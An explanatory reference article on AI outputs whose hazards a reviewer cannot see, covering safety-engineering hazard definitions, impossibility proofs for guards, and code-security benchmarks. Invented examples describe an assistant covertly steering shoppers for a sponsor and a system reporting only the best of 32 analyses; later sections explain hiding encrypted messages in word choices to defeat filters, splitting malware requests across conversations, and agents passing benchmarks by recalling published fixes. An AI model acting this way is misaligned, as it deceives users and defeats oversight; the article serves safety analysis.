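# AI outputs whose hazard cannot be recognized by inspecting them

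## Hazards, system boundaries and what a reviewer can see

An AI output, such as a piece of code, a statistical analysis or a paragraph of advice, can cause harm when somebody relies on it even though a careful reader finds nothing wrong with it. The study of such outputs draws on computer security, statistics and safety engineering, which works out in advance how systems such as aircraft, railways or chemical plants could hurt people. Safety engineers often describe a hazard as a condition that somebody can observe where the system meets the outside world, such as two aircraft flying too close together. Many safeguards for AI systems rely on a similar idea. A reviewer, who may be a person or another program, reads each output before anyone uses it and holds back the bad ones. Inspection here means judging an output from its content alone, without running it, repeating the work or knowing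 how it was produced. When inspection cannot reveal a hazard, it also seems hard to describe that hazard in the engineers' usual way.

### A patch, an analysis and a recommendation

Three invented cases make the problem concrete.

A developer asks an AI system to repair a library that reads image files. The patched code calculates how much memory to reserve for a picture by multiplying its width, its height and four bytes per pixel. Every picture in the test suite loads correctly. But the code uses 32-bit arithmetic, so a result above about 4.29 billion wraps around and starts again from zero, without an error. A picture with a stated width of 32,768 pixels and height of 32,769 needs 4,295,098,368 bytes, but the program reserves only 131,072, enough for a single row. The second row then overwrites whatever is next in memory, and an attacker who chooses those bytes may be able to take over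 the program. A defect that an attacker can exploit is called a vulnerability, whether or not anyone introduced it deliberately.

Suppose a government department asks an AI system whether a job-training scheme raised wages. The analysis involves five decisions, such as which years to compare, whether to drop the very highest earners, and whether to count people who left the scheme early. Each decision has two reasonable options, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible analyses. The system runs them all and reports only the one in which the scheme looks best, without telling the department about the other 31. A competent reviewer would accept every choice in the reported analysis.

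A shopper asks an assistant which vacuum cleaner to buy. The company that runs the assistant has instructed it to favour a sponsor's model. The assistant correctly says that this model has a five-year guarantee and runs quietly, and that a rival weighs more. It leaves out that the rival costs half as much and cleans better. This is an example of steering, which means moving a reader toward a choice or belief for a reason the reader isn't told.

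### Losses, hazards and constraints

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) provides a vocabulary for such cases. It describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in complex systems that starts from the premise that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to cut the descent engines at touchdown. Engineers knew that the sensors on the landing legs would produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this into the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface, even though each part had done its job. The defensible analysis of the training scheme is somewhat similar, in that it is unsound as a whole although its parts are sound.

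STPA starts from a list of losses that the stakeholders draw up beforehand. A loss involves something they value and can be any outcome they find unacceptable, such as injury, damage to a vehicle, a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information or unhappy customers. This definition is broad enough to cover all three examples. The patch can lead to theft of data, the analysis to public money spent on a scheme that does not work, and the recommendation to a customer paying more for a worse machine.

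Leveson and Thomas define a system as a set of components that act together toward a common goal. Its boundary is an abstraction that the analyst chooses. They advise drawing it around the parts that the designers have some control over and treating everything else as the environment. If a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material, the number of deaths may depend on the wind and the nearest city. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, so they should direct their analysis at the release.

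A hazard, then, is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss when it meets some worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas give three criteria for a well-formed one:

- It is a state or condition of the system as a whole, as opposed to a cause inside one component or a state of the environment.
- It will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment.
- It is a state or condition that the designers want to prevent.

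The first criterion excludes "brake failure", since it refers to a component and a possible cause. The second includes states that usually do no harm. For example, a chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even on a day when the wind carries the gas out to sea. The handbook's counterexample for the third is "aircraft in flight", which could end in a loss, but which nobody wants to prevent because aircraft are built to fly. By the same reasoning, "an AI system writes code that people run" is not a hazard, because people bought the system for that purpose.

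The handbook also offers a formula. A hazard consists of a system, an unsafe condition and a link to the losses that may follow. A safety constraint, the condition that must hold if the hazard is not to occur, has the same shape with the condition inverted. The standard example is the separation of aircraft:

| | System | Condition | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard H-1 | Aircraft | fly closer together than the separation standards allow | Losses L-1, L-2, L-4 and L-5 |
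| Constraint SC-1 | Aircraft | must keep at least the standard distance from each other and from objects | Hazard H-1 |

The L-numbers stand for death or injury, loss of or damage to the vehicle, loss of the mission and loss of customer satisfaction. An engineer can read the chain from left to right and downward to find what to build. If the aircraft keep their distance, they cannot collide with each other, and the designers can decide later how to keep them apart.

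Leveson and Thomas warn against using words such as "unsafe" or "unintended" to describe a hazard, because the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means. "The aircraft experiences unsafe flight" gives an engineer no useful information, and neither does "the assistant gives unsafe advice". Yet that wording comes to mind when nobody can point to anything wrong in the advice.

### Hazards at the interface

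In *An Ontological Interpretation of the Hazard Concept for Safety-Critical Systems*, Zhou, Hänninen and colleagues (2017) compared Leveson's STPA definition with those in the American military standard MIL-STD-882 and the European railway signalling standard EN 50129. They found it unclear whether a hazard is a state of the system alone or a combination of system and environment. They propose the second reading, in which a hazard is a situation that already includes a possible victim and the victim's exposure to harm, such as a train that has missed a red signal ahead of a crossing used by cars and people. On that reading, the patched image library would become a hazard only once a program that accepts files from strangers had loaded it. Under the STPA definition it is a hazard before then, because the worst-case environment includes such a program and an attacker. The STPA definition suits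 hidden defects better, since people who release a library rarely know where it will be used.

Safety engineers commonly place hazards at the boundary between a system and its environment. Acmena, a safety consultancy, says that accidents occur in the environment and hazards at the boundary. It gives the example of a cleaning system that leaves a kitchen floor wet, with nobody closing off the area. Both states belong to the cleaning system, and together they create the hazard "wet floor open to public". The hazard then exists, and whether somebody walks in and falls depends on the environment.

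Railway standards use this picture to divide work between the railway authority and the supplier. CENELEC's *Systematic allocation of safety integrity requirements* (2001), a since-withdrawn report from the European committee for electrotechnical standards, describes the interface between a signalling system and the surrounding railway using a list of hazards, each with a tolerable rate. The railway authority identifies the hazards and works out how often each may occur. The supplier designs the equipment, analyses what could cause each hazard and shows that the design stays within the rates. Each hazard on the list also has a contractual role, and CENELEC said that one purpose of the method was to clarify responsibilities.

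In the 2018 edition of EN 50129, which NEN (2018) issued in the Netherlands, hazards depend on where the analyst draws the system boundary, and the cause of a system-level hazard can itself be a hazard at the level of a subsystem. In the case of the patch, if the boundary encloses only the AI system, the hazard is that the system delivers code with a memory error. If the boundary encloses the whole development team, including testers and reviewers, the faulty patch is a cause, and the hazard is that the team releases a library that lets a crafted file overwrite memory. An analyst could also word the hazard in other ways, some of which do not mention the output.

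Whether an event counts as a hazard of a system depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The European Union's railway agency (ERA, 2022) cites a "core hazard" for the European Train Control System (ETCS), the equipment that supervises a train's speed and tells it how far it may go. The hazard is that the train exceeds the safe speed or distance "as advised to ETCS". That final phrase limits the hazard to the information the equipment has received. If somebody upstream supplies a wrong speed limit and the train obeys it, then on a plain reading this hazard has not occurred, although the train may well derail. Responsibility for that danger has to lie with someone other than those responsible for ETCS.

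### Why engineers want hazards they can observe

An observer can look at the system's output or action and establish whether a condition such as minimum separation or excess speed holds. Such conditions are observable boundary states, and engineers have practical reasons to prefer them.

Because separation is a distance, testers can simulate an encounter between two aircraft and measure the gap. Inspectors can also count losses of separation in service, and they need that count to check from experience whether a system stays within its tolerable rate.

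Enforcing a safety constraint depends on observation. Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a control problem, in which a controller acts on a process and uses feedback to learn what its actions achieved. Air traffic controllers can keep aircraft apart because they know where the aircraft are. Without that information, the constraint would still apply, but nobody could enforce it. The same holds for a guard, a program that reads an AI output before use and blocks or passes it. A guard can enforce "no message leaves the company network with customer records in it" only as far as it can recognize customer records.

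Accountability is also harder when nobody can establish that a hazard occurred, because the supplier and the customer are left arguing over whether anything happened. When a train runs past its permitted distance, by contrast, the data recorder shows that it did, so people can go on to argue about who was responsible.

Existing hazard lists for AI systems mix hazards that a reviewer can recognize by inspecting the output with hazards that a reviewer can't. For example, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists an agent that transmits sensitive data to outsiders and, two rows down, one that "embeds sensitive data in seemingly benign outputs".

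### A hazard can exist before anyone can tell

Observability is useful, but it is not part of the definition of a hazard. The three criteria concern what the state is, where it leads and whether designers want to prevent it. The handbook covers detection in a separate constraint, SC-3, which applies when prevention has failed. If aircraft violate minimum separation, the system must detect the violation and act to prevent a collision. Requiring detection would be pointless if violation and detection were the same event. Two aircraft that pass too close in cloud while the radar is out of order are in the hazardous state even if nobody detects it.

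Railway engineers also measure how long a fault goes undetected. The November 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the new edition of the signalling standard, defines "fault detection time" as the interval between a failure and the detection of the resulting fault. The older term, "undetected fault time", is now deprecated. A second interval, the negation time, runs from detection until the equipment has enforced a safe state. A fault is only a possible cause of a hazard, but the same accounting applies to hazards and affects the design. A worked example in the 2001 report analyses the dangers of a level crossing and lists "undetected failure of light signals" and "undetected failure of barriers" among the causes, each with its own rate. The 2018 edition of EN 50129, as NEN published it, requires that where safety depends on independent functions, detecting a fault and moving to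 a safe state take no longer than the tolerable rate allows.

So an engineer can accept that a hazard exists even when nobody can see it. But the railway method assumes that the hazard is eventually detected and that somebody can estimate how long this takes. Signalling equipment checks itself on a known schedule, whereas the patch has no such schedule. The library is in the hazardous state from the day the team releases it, and the error may go undetected until a researcher happens to find it or an attacker uses it.

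### Why inspection can fail

Reviewers miss the hazard for different reasons in the three examples, so the remedies differ too. The classification below is original to this reference and does not come from the STPA literature or the railway standards.

The patch's defect is present in the output but hard to find. The code contains the three factors and the 32-bit type, and a reviewer who thinks to multiply 32,768 by 32,769 by four will see the overflow within a minute. Thinking of that calculation is difficult because the parser accepts an enormous range of files, the tests try only a handful, and the error appears only at sizes that no ordinary picture has. A more experienced reviewer or a better tool is more likely to find the defect, even though no general procedure can settle every question about a program's behaviour from its code.

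Even a more skilled reviewer could not find the problem with the wage analysis by reading it, because the problem is how the AI system selected it from other analyses. Suppose that a second department had fixed the same five choices before it saw the data and run only that analysis. The two write-ups could be identical, so a reviewer who had nothing else would have to judge them the same way, even though the second department's deserves more trust. Suppose also that the scheme had no effect on wages and that each analysis had a one-in-twenty chance of showing a benefit by luck. The second department would then wrongly report a benefit 5% of the time. The first department, which received the best of 32 analyses, would do so with probability 1 − 0.95³², about 81%, if the results were independent. Because all 32 analyses use the same people, the results are not independent and the true figure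 will be lower, though never below 5%. The reviewer cannot work out how much lower from the chosen analysis without knowing how many analyses the system ran, which only the system's records could show.

The recommendation depends on facts outside the output. Some are about the world, such as the rival's price and cleaning performance, and a reviewer who knows them can notice the omission. The instruction to favour the sponsor is harder to detect, because an assistant with no sponsor and patchy knowledge of vacuum cleaners could write the same true sentences in good faith.

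These categories overlap. How a result was selected is, strictly speaking, also a fact outside the document. It belongs in its own category because anyone with the data can repeat the analysis and see how much the answer changes, whereas repeating an analysis of vacuum cleaners would never reveal a sponsorship deal. One output can also fall into more than one category. For example, whether an attacker can reach the error in the image library depends on whether the surrounding program, which is not included in the patch, rejects oversized pictures first.

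The sponsored answer also makes it harder to say what counts as a loss. If the honest assistant and the sponsored one produce identical words, the shopper buys the same machine at the same price, and the only difference is the reason for the recommendation. Under the handbook's rule, the stakeholders decide whether that difference is a loss. Shoppers who believe they are getting impartial advice would probably count it as one. A label disclosing the sponsorship would end the steering without changing the rest of the answer, but the shopper might still buy the worse vacuum cleaner.

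## What proofs say about judging outputs by inspection

A more skilled reviewer would probably have caught the overflow in the patched image library. But computer scientists have proved that no method, however skilled the reviewer, can tell from the code, for every possible program, whether it will do harm.

### Rice's theorem

The proof starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. Suppose a tester could read any program and correctly predict whether it will stop when it receives its own text as input. A programmer could then write a program that runs the tester on whatever text it receives, loops forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". When this program receives its own text, it does the opposite of the prediction, so no such tester can exist.

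In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can sort all programs correctly. For example, a simple search can tell whether a program's text contains the word "delete", but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it deletes the user's files.

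No automated guard can correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless. For any computation C, one can write a program that runs C and then deletes the user's files. This program is harmful if C stops and harmless if C runs forever. A guard that classified every such program correctly would therefore also determine whether every C stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. For example, C could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether the resulting program is harmful would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742.

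Harm is easier to confirm than safety. Anyone who runs a harmful program for long enough will see it do harm, but no run, however long, proves that a program will stay harmless. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) restates Rice's theorem in terms of the actions a program performs. The original version concerns the results that programs return, and a program can do damage without returning any.

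Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had earlier applied Rice's theorem to language models in *LLM Censorship*. A provider that wants to block malware might define acceptable code by what the code does. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that no algorithm could then decide, for every program a model might write, whether it is acceptable. They conceded that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but cited the long struggle to detect viruses as evidence that the difficulty also arises in practice.

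Rice's theorem concerns an extreme case of a defect that is present in the output but hard to find. It rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about a particular one, so the theorem doesn't explain why a reviewer would miss the overflow in the image library. If width and height are 32-bit numbers, testing all 2⁶⁴ possible pairs at a billion a second would take almost 600 years, but a line of algebra shows that the calculation overflows exactly when width times height reaches 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

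### When a perfect guard exists

Amer and colleagues ask when a guard could be perfect. Their November 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed, but its central proof is short enough to check by hand.

They treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, with every other output permitted. Their guard reads the prompt as well as the output and always reaches a verdict. They define three properties:

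- A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output.
- A guard is *permissive* if it passes every permitted output.
- A guard is *exact* if it is both sound and permissive.

A guard that blocks everything is sound, and one that passes everything is permissive, but it is harder to build an exact guard, which is both. Theorem 1 of the paper applies to a model that can emit every finite string, given a suitable prompt and random choices. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for every string and in finite time, whether the policy forbids it.

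If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. The proof in the other direction starts from an exact guard and builds the algorithm:

1. Take any string. Go through all combinations of prompt and random choices in a fixed order until the model produces that string. The search always ends, because the model can emit every string.
2. Run the guard on the string together with the prompt that the search found. The prompt matters because the guard only has to be right about outputs that the model can give to that prompt.
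3. Read off the verdict. An exact guard blocks the string if the policy forbids it and passes it otherwise, so the search and the guard together decide the policy.

It follows that an undecidable policy has no exact guard. By Rice's theorem, "no program that deletes the user's files" is such a policy.

Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many strings. If one were wrong about only finitely many, somebody could list the exceptions and correct them, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. If the guard is sound, all of its mistakes are permitted outputs that it blocks. Using a language model as the guard doesn't help, since that is also a program. Randomizing the guard doesn't help either, because Amer and colleagues prove that every randomized guard for such a policy has at least a 50% chance of being wrong about some output.

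The theorem builds on older work. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compared ways of enforcing security rules on programs, and Amer and colleagues credit it with the corresponding result for tools that analyse code without running it. They also credit Glukhov and colleagues with one direction of the theorem for outputs that describe programs.

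Theorem 1 does not apply to the two departments' identical wage reports, or to a sponsored recommendation and an honest one with the same wording. A policy that is a set of strings must forbid both texts in a pair or neither, so even a guard with unlimited computing power could not tell them apart.

### What the theorem leaves open

A guard can be wrong about infinitely many strings and still be wrong very rarely. Suppose a finite list of outputs accounts for 99.9% of what a model emits in ordinary use. A guard that passed the permitted outputs on the list and blocked everything else would be sound, and it would wrongly block at most one output in a thousand. Such a guard exists for every policy, although for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can work out the correct verdicts for every such list. Amer and colleagues therefore say their theorem sets no lower limit on a guard's average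 error, and advise policymakers to specify a tolerated error rate.

A low average error rate is less reassuring when someone is trying to defeat the guard. Amer and colleagues calculate the minimum expected loss per use by multiplying the share of uses that come from an attacker, the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden output past the guard, and the smallest loss that such an output causes. If one use in a thousand is an attack, half of the attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $100,000, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, however low the error rate is among ordinary users.

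The theorem also assumes that outputs can be of any length. Real models have a length limit, so in principle a finite table could list every forbidden output and serve as an exact guard. Somebody would still have to find out what belongs in the table, and for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the correct guard for every length limit. This doesn't mean that a guard for one particular system is impossible to build or would take a lot of computation.

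Restricting the programs can also help. If every program is certain to stop within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, a tester can find out what it does on a given input by running it, though that goes beyond inspection.

A guard might also accept a program only if it comes with a formal proof, for example that it never writes outside the memory it has reserved. A computer can check each step of a proof mechanically, even when the proof was hard to find. The guard would reject the faulty patch, because no valid proof of a false claim exists. It would also reject a correct patch if nobody had supplied a proof, and by Theorem 1 any sound guard for an undecidable policy must reject infinitely many good programs. Amer and colleagues point out that engineers have nevertheless verified whole systems this way, including the core of an operating system. A proof covers only the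 property that somebody specified, so a patch with a valid proof about memory could still display pictures upside down.

Amer and colleagues extend their result to messages that instruct a reader, assuming that the reader carries out any encoded program exactly and has unlimited time and memory. No person meets these conditions, and the researchers state that the extension is not a theorem about persuasion.

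### Filters that take too long and readers who hold a key

Even when an exact filter exists, it may take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen if a certain kind of cryptographic puzzle is as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer, even ones with more computing power than the model that wrote the answer.

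The puzzle is a time lock, which Ronald Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996. The solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number n. Each squaring uses the result of the one before, so extra computers do not help. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut, because n is the product of two primes that only they know.

In a toy version, n is 7 × 11 = 77, the starting number is 2, and the solver must square ten times modulo 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows the two primes can skip these steps. Dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits and the number of squarings is enormous.

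Ball and colleagues use such puzzles to hide a message in ordinary text. A language model chooses its words partly at random. When "big" and "large" are equally likely, an ordinary model picks one at random. An altered model can instead use the next bit of an encrypted message, writing "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. Because the encrypted message looks random, the text looks just like the ordinary model's. Someone who knows the ordinary model can recover the bits from the words, but must then solve the puzzle to read the message. A filter without enough time to solve it cannot reliably tell the altered model's texts from harmless ones.

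The hidden message still has to cause harm. Ball and colleagues represent harm by an "oracle", a function that scores each text and stands for the text's effects in the world. Neither the model nor the filter has access to it. Their proof constructs an oracle that recovers the hidden message and scores the text accordingly. It therefore shows that some model and some standard of harm exist for which no efficient filter works. It doesn't show that efficient filters must fail on ordinary vulnerabilities or bad advice. Nor does it cover an example they give of an output that is hard to judge, a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients.

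They concede that the models they built for a related theorem about filtering prompts are contrived, but reply that flaws that look artificial have often led to real attacks in cryptography, and cite a theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. These precedents are a reason to take the construction seriously, though they don't show how often a filter would encounter one. The hidden message can be recovered from the text given enough time, so the construction belongs with the defects that are present in the output but hard to find.

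Glukhov and colleagues' second result also holds for outputs of limited length. They assume that a model can follow instructions for any code, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden after encoding if its recipient can decode it. A code can pair some permitted texts with an equal number of forbidden ones, so that a user who knows the code can receive a permitted text and recover the forbidden one. A provider that doesn't know which codes its users have must therefore forbid every text or permit them all.

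This uses the word "forbidden" very broadly. It would rule out "good morning" because two people might have agreed that it stands for a bomb recipe, although the recipient would then need to have the recipe already. The argument is more persuasive for ordinary encryption, where a short key decrypts a long text that the user did not have before. Glukhov and colleagues accept that practical attackers would rely on codes of this kind. The hazard in these cases depends on what the recipient can decode, which is not part of the output.

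### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

A guard has to predict from a program's code whether it will ever delete the user's files, whereas a monitor watches the program run and only has to recognize a deletion that is about to happen. Amer and colleagues prove that, because of this difference, an exact monitor can exist where no exact guard does.

Suppose that every deletion goes through one command to the operating system, and that the monitor can intercept it. The monitor stops a program when, and only when, it issues that command, so it prevents every deletion and never stops a program that wasn't about to delete something. It lets the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture keep running, even if the search never ends, and stops it only if the search succeeds and the program tries to delete the files.

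This only works if the designers can name the forbidden actions, and if the monitor can observe and prevent every action. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* distinguishes actions that a monitor can only observe from those it can also control. For example, a monitor on a trading program can record a fall in prices but can't stop it.

For the image library, the forbidden action is a write outside the reserved memory. An environment that checks every write can halt the program when the second row of the picture starts to overwrite something else, even if nobody has found the overflow in the code. The program crashes, but the attacker doesn't take it over.

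Monitoring helps much less when the harm lies in the text a system delivers. An AI system that saves a vulnerable program to disk performs an ordinary file operation, and the shopping assistant only displays a paragraph. The monitor must therefore decide before delivery whether the text is forbidden, which is the same problem the guard faces. Amer and colleagues prove that no monitor can be exact if the policy on delivered texts is undecidable.

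A monitor also observes only one run of a program. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) excludes from its definition of execution monitoring any mechanism that uses information about other possible runs. This limit matters for the sponsored recommendation, where the question is what the assistant would have said if someone else had paid.

### Requirements that concern several runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of requirements that can't be judged from a single run. They call the record of one run a trace. Some requirements apply to each trace separately, such as a rule that a program must not write to the network after reading a file. An inspector can find a breach of this rule in the log of one run. A hyperproperty, by contrast, is a requirement on the whole set of traces that a system can produce. One of their examples is that the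 average response time over all runs must stay below one second. One slow run doesn't break this rule, because faster runs may bring the average down.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, a hyperproperty from computer security, in 1982. Under it, users with a low security clearance must see exactly the same thing if all commands from users with a high clearance are removed from a run.

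The same idea can express the requirement that the advice does not depend on who pays. The sponsor's payment takes the place of the secret commands, and the shopper takes the place of the user with low clearance. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives a formula for a close relative of noninterference called observational determinism. Adapted to the shopping assistant, it becomes:

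For all runs π and π′: if question(π) = question(π′), then answer(π) = answer(π′).

"Question" here includes everything that may legitimately affect the advice, such as the shopper's budget and current prices. The formula does not include the sponsor, so changing the sponsor must not change the answer.

Suppose the assistant recommends model A when A's maker pays and model B when B's maker pays. Neither answer alone breaks the requirement that recommendations not depend on who pays, but the pair does. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate the general point with a system that freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. An observer who sees a 1 can't tell whether it is the secret. If the system is restricted to always output the secret bit, it leaks the secret every time, even though the original system could have produced any of the same outputs.

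A tester can check such a requirement by running two copies of the system side by side and comparing them. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this works whenever a fixed number of runs is enough to expose any breach. Finkbeiner describes algorithms that can fully settle the question for systems with a finite number of states. A language model with 100,000 possible tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts, so in practice testers can check only a sample of runs. They also need to change the sponsor while keeping everything else the same, which neither a shopper nor a reviewer who has only the finished answer can do.

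Randomness makes the comparison harder. An assistant may phrase its answer differently each time, and it would then fail the formula above even if it had no sponsor. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a looser version for such systems, generalized noninterference, which amounts to requiring that any answer possible with one sponsor is also possible with another. But an assistant could meet this requirement while recommending a vacuum cleaner 99 times in 100 when its maker pays and once in 100 when a rival does. No finite number of runs can show that an assistant violates the requirement either, since a missing answer might still appear later. It is more useful to compare how often each recommendation appears, as experimenters do when they measure steering. This takes many runs with each sponsor, because a single pair could differ by chance.

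The wage analysis fits the same pattern, with the wages in place of the sponsor. Shuffling the wages among the participants would not change the five choices the department fixed in advance, but it would often lead the AI system that searched all 32 analyses to choose a different one. A tester with access to the system could run it on the real and shuffled data and see whether its choices change. This test is stricter than good practice requires, since an honest analyst may also react to the data, for example by removing a salary with an obvious extra zero. A change is therefore a reason to look at the records, but it does not prove that anyone selected the result.

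Some breaches take more than two runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into several shares and must never output all of them across its runs. Each share on its own is harmless. Glukhov and colleagues describe a similar attack on language models, in which a user requests the parts of a ransomware program in separate conversations and then assembles them. Every part can be ordinary code, such as a function that encrypts a file. Checking each conversation separately then gives no reason to block any of them.

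## Experiments on finding vulnerabilities in code

Researchers measure how often reviewers miss defects like the overflow in the image library by giving them code with vulnerabilities already known to the researchers and counting how many the reviewers find. Rice's theorem doesn't predict this rate.

### What human reviewers find

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, and no developer found all of them. More experienced developers did not necessarily do better.

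Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, did not mention security at first. They asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. The code used input from outside without checking it, and each participant received one of two versions at random:

- In one version, the program pasted an employee ID straight into a database query. Someone who typed a fragment of a query instead of an ID could change what the database did. This is called SQL injection, and it appears in many textbooks.
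- In the other version, the program accepted an amount without checking its limits, and a user could benefit by entering a negative number.

Of the 80 participants who received the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the 66 who received the unchecked amount (21%) noticed it, although the two flaws have the same root cause and a similar remedy. About half of each group found an ordinary bug that the researchers had added to check attention, so lack of effort does not explain the difference.

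The researchers then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the unchecked amount. The remaining 60 participants, 41% of the total, never found the flaw in their version. Reviewers of a real patch have less information, because nobody can tell them in advance that it contains a vulnerability.

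Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested the effect of asking code reviewers to look for security problems, an instruction that a company could realistically give. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users of a web service. The code had two flaws. It protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break, and after a database error it could write a user's unencrypted password to a log file. One group received no special instructions. The other three were asked to look for security problems, and two of those also received a checklist.

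| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| Same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| Same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Asking people to look for security problems raised detection from 3% to 46% for the log and from 21% to 61% for MD5. The eightfold improvement that Braz and colleagues report is a ratio of odds. The detection rate roughly tripled for MD5 and rose about fifteenfold for the log, but only one person had found the log problem without being asked to look. That person worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs.

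The checklists made no significant further difference. Even with a short list tailored to the flaws in the code, 22 of 41 reviewers missed the password in the log.

The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and more than two thirds of the people who opened the study's page didn't finish, so the percentages may not apply to a company's own reviewers. The comparison between groups is more informative, because everyone read the same code and only the instructions differed. Everyday review is probably closer to the group without instructions. Braz and colleagues (2021) cite a study of the Chromium browser project in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

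### Code that works and code that is also secure

Many teams accept a patch when it passes the project's tests. To find out how often AI-written code passes such tests and is still vulnerable, researchers score the two things separately. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes, with 186 tasks from real open-source projects. They made each task as follows:

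1. Find a change in which a project's developers fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it.
2. Return to the version before the fix and delete the feature that contained the vulnerability.
3. Ask an AI agent to write the feature again, describing what it should do but not the vulnerability.
4. Run the project's ordinary functional tests on the result, and then the security tests that came with the fix.

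Each task has an average of 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests. The agent that did best on the functional tests used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Its code worked for 57% of the tasks, but was both working and secure for only 11.8%. About four in five of its working patches were therefore vulnerable.

In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used system for building websites. Its version gave the right answers, but it answered immediately for accounts without a usable password. The original developers' secure version does a dummy calculation for these accounts, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. Without that calculation, an attacker can time the responses and work out which usernames exist. The functional tests did not reveal this because they checked only the answers, not the response times.

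More specific warnings helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they asked it to identify the likely risks itself, that share rose to 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell from 57% to 50%. These gains are much smaller than the gain among human reviewers in *Less is More*, although writing secure code is a different task from finding flaws in someone else's code.

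Newer systems do better on the SusVibes tests. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code and so has a commercial interest in the subject, repeated some of the tests with similar results and then extended them to newer models. The table compares its scores with the original SusVibes score. The last column is the share of working solutions that were also secure. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor are programs that let a model edit files and run commands.

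| Agent and model | Date | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | December 2025 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The April result comes from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, where it was still the best secure score at the end of May. The September results come from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). Fable 5.1 produced 156 patches that passed every functional test, and 67 of them were also secure. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives Fable's secure score as 36.9%, which differs from Haynes's result by one task. Endor Labs estimates an uncertainty of two to three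 percentage points, so repeating the test could easily change the ranking of the two newest systems.

Some agents also passed by recalling or looking up the published fix. In an initial evaluation by Endor Labs, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code had a secure score of 23.5%, but the published score is 14.5% because it excludes confirmed cases of this. The September scores exclude them too. Compagna points out that comparing the finished patch with the known fix can miss these cases, because an agent may recall the fix and then change it. The record of the agent's edits can still show where the fix came from.

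Other benchmarks show a similar gap. The best agent tested in *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave a correct and secure solution in 23.8% of cases. *AutoSUIT Bench* (2026) covers 232 types of weakness in C/C++, Java and Python. In every language, models passed functional tests more often than security tests, and they did worse on weaknesses that rank lower on the standard lists.

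These percentages don't measure the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable. SusVibes consists entirely of features that human developers had once written insecurely, so its tasks are harder than average. On the other hand, a solution that passes the security tests is free of one known flaw but may contain others.

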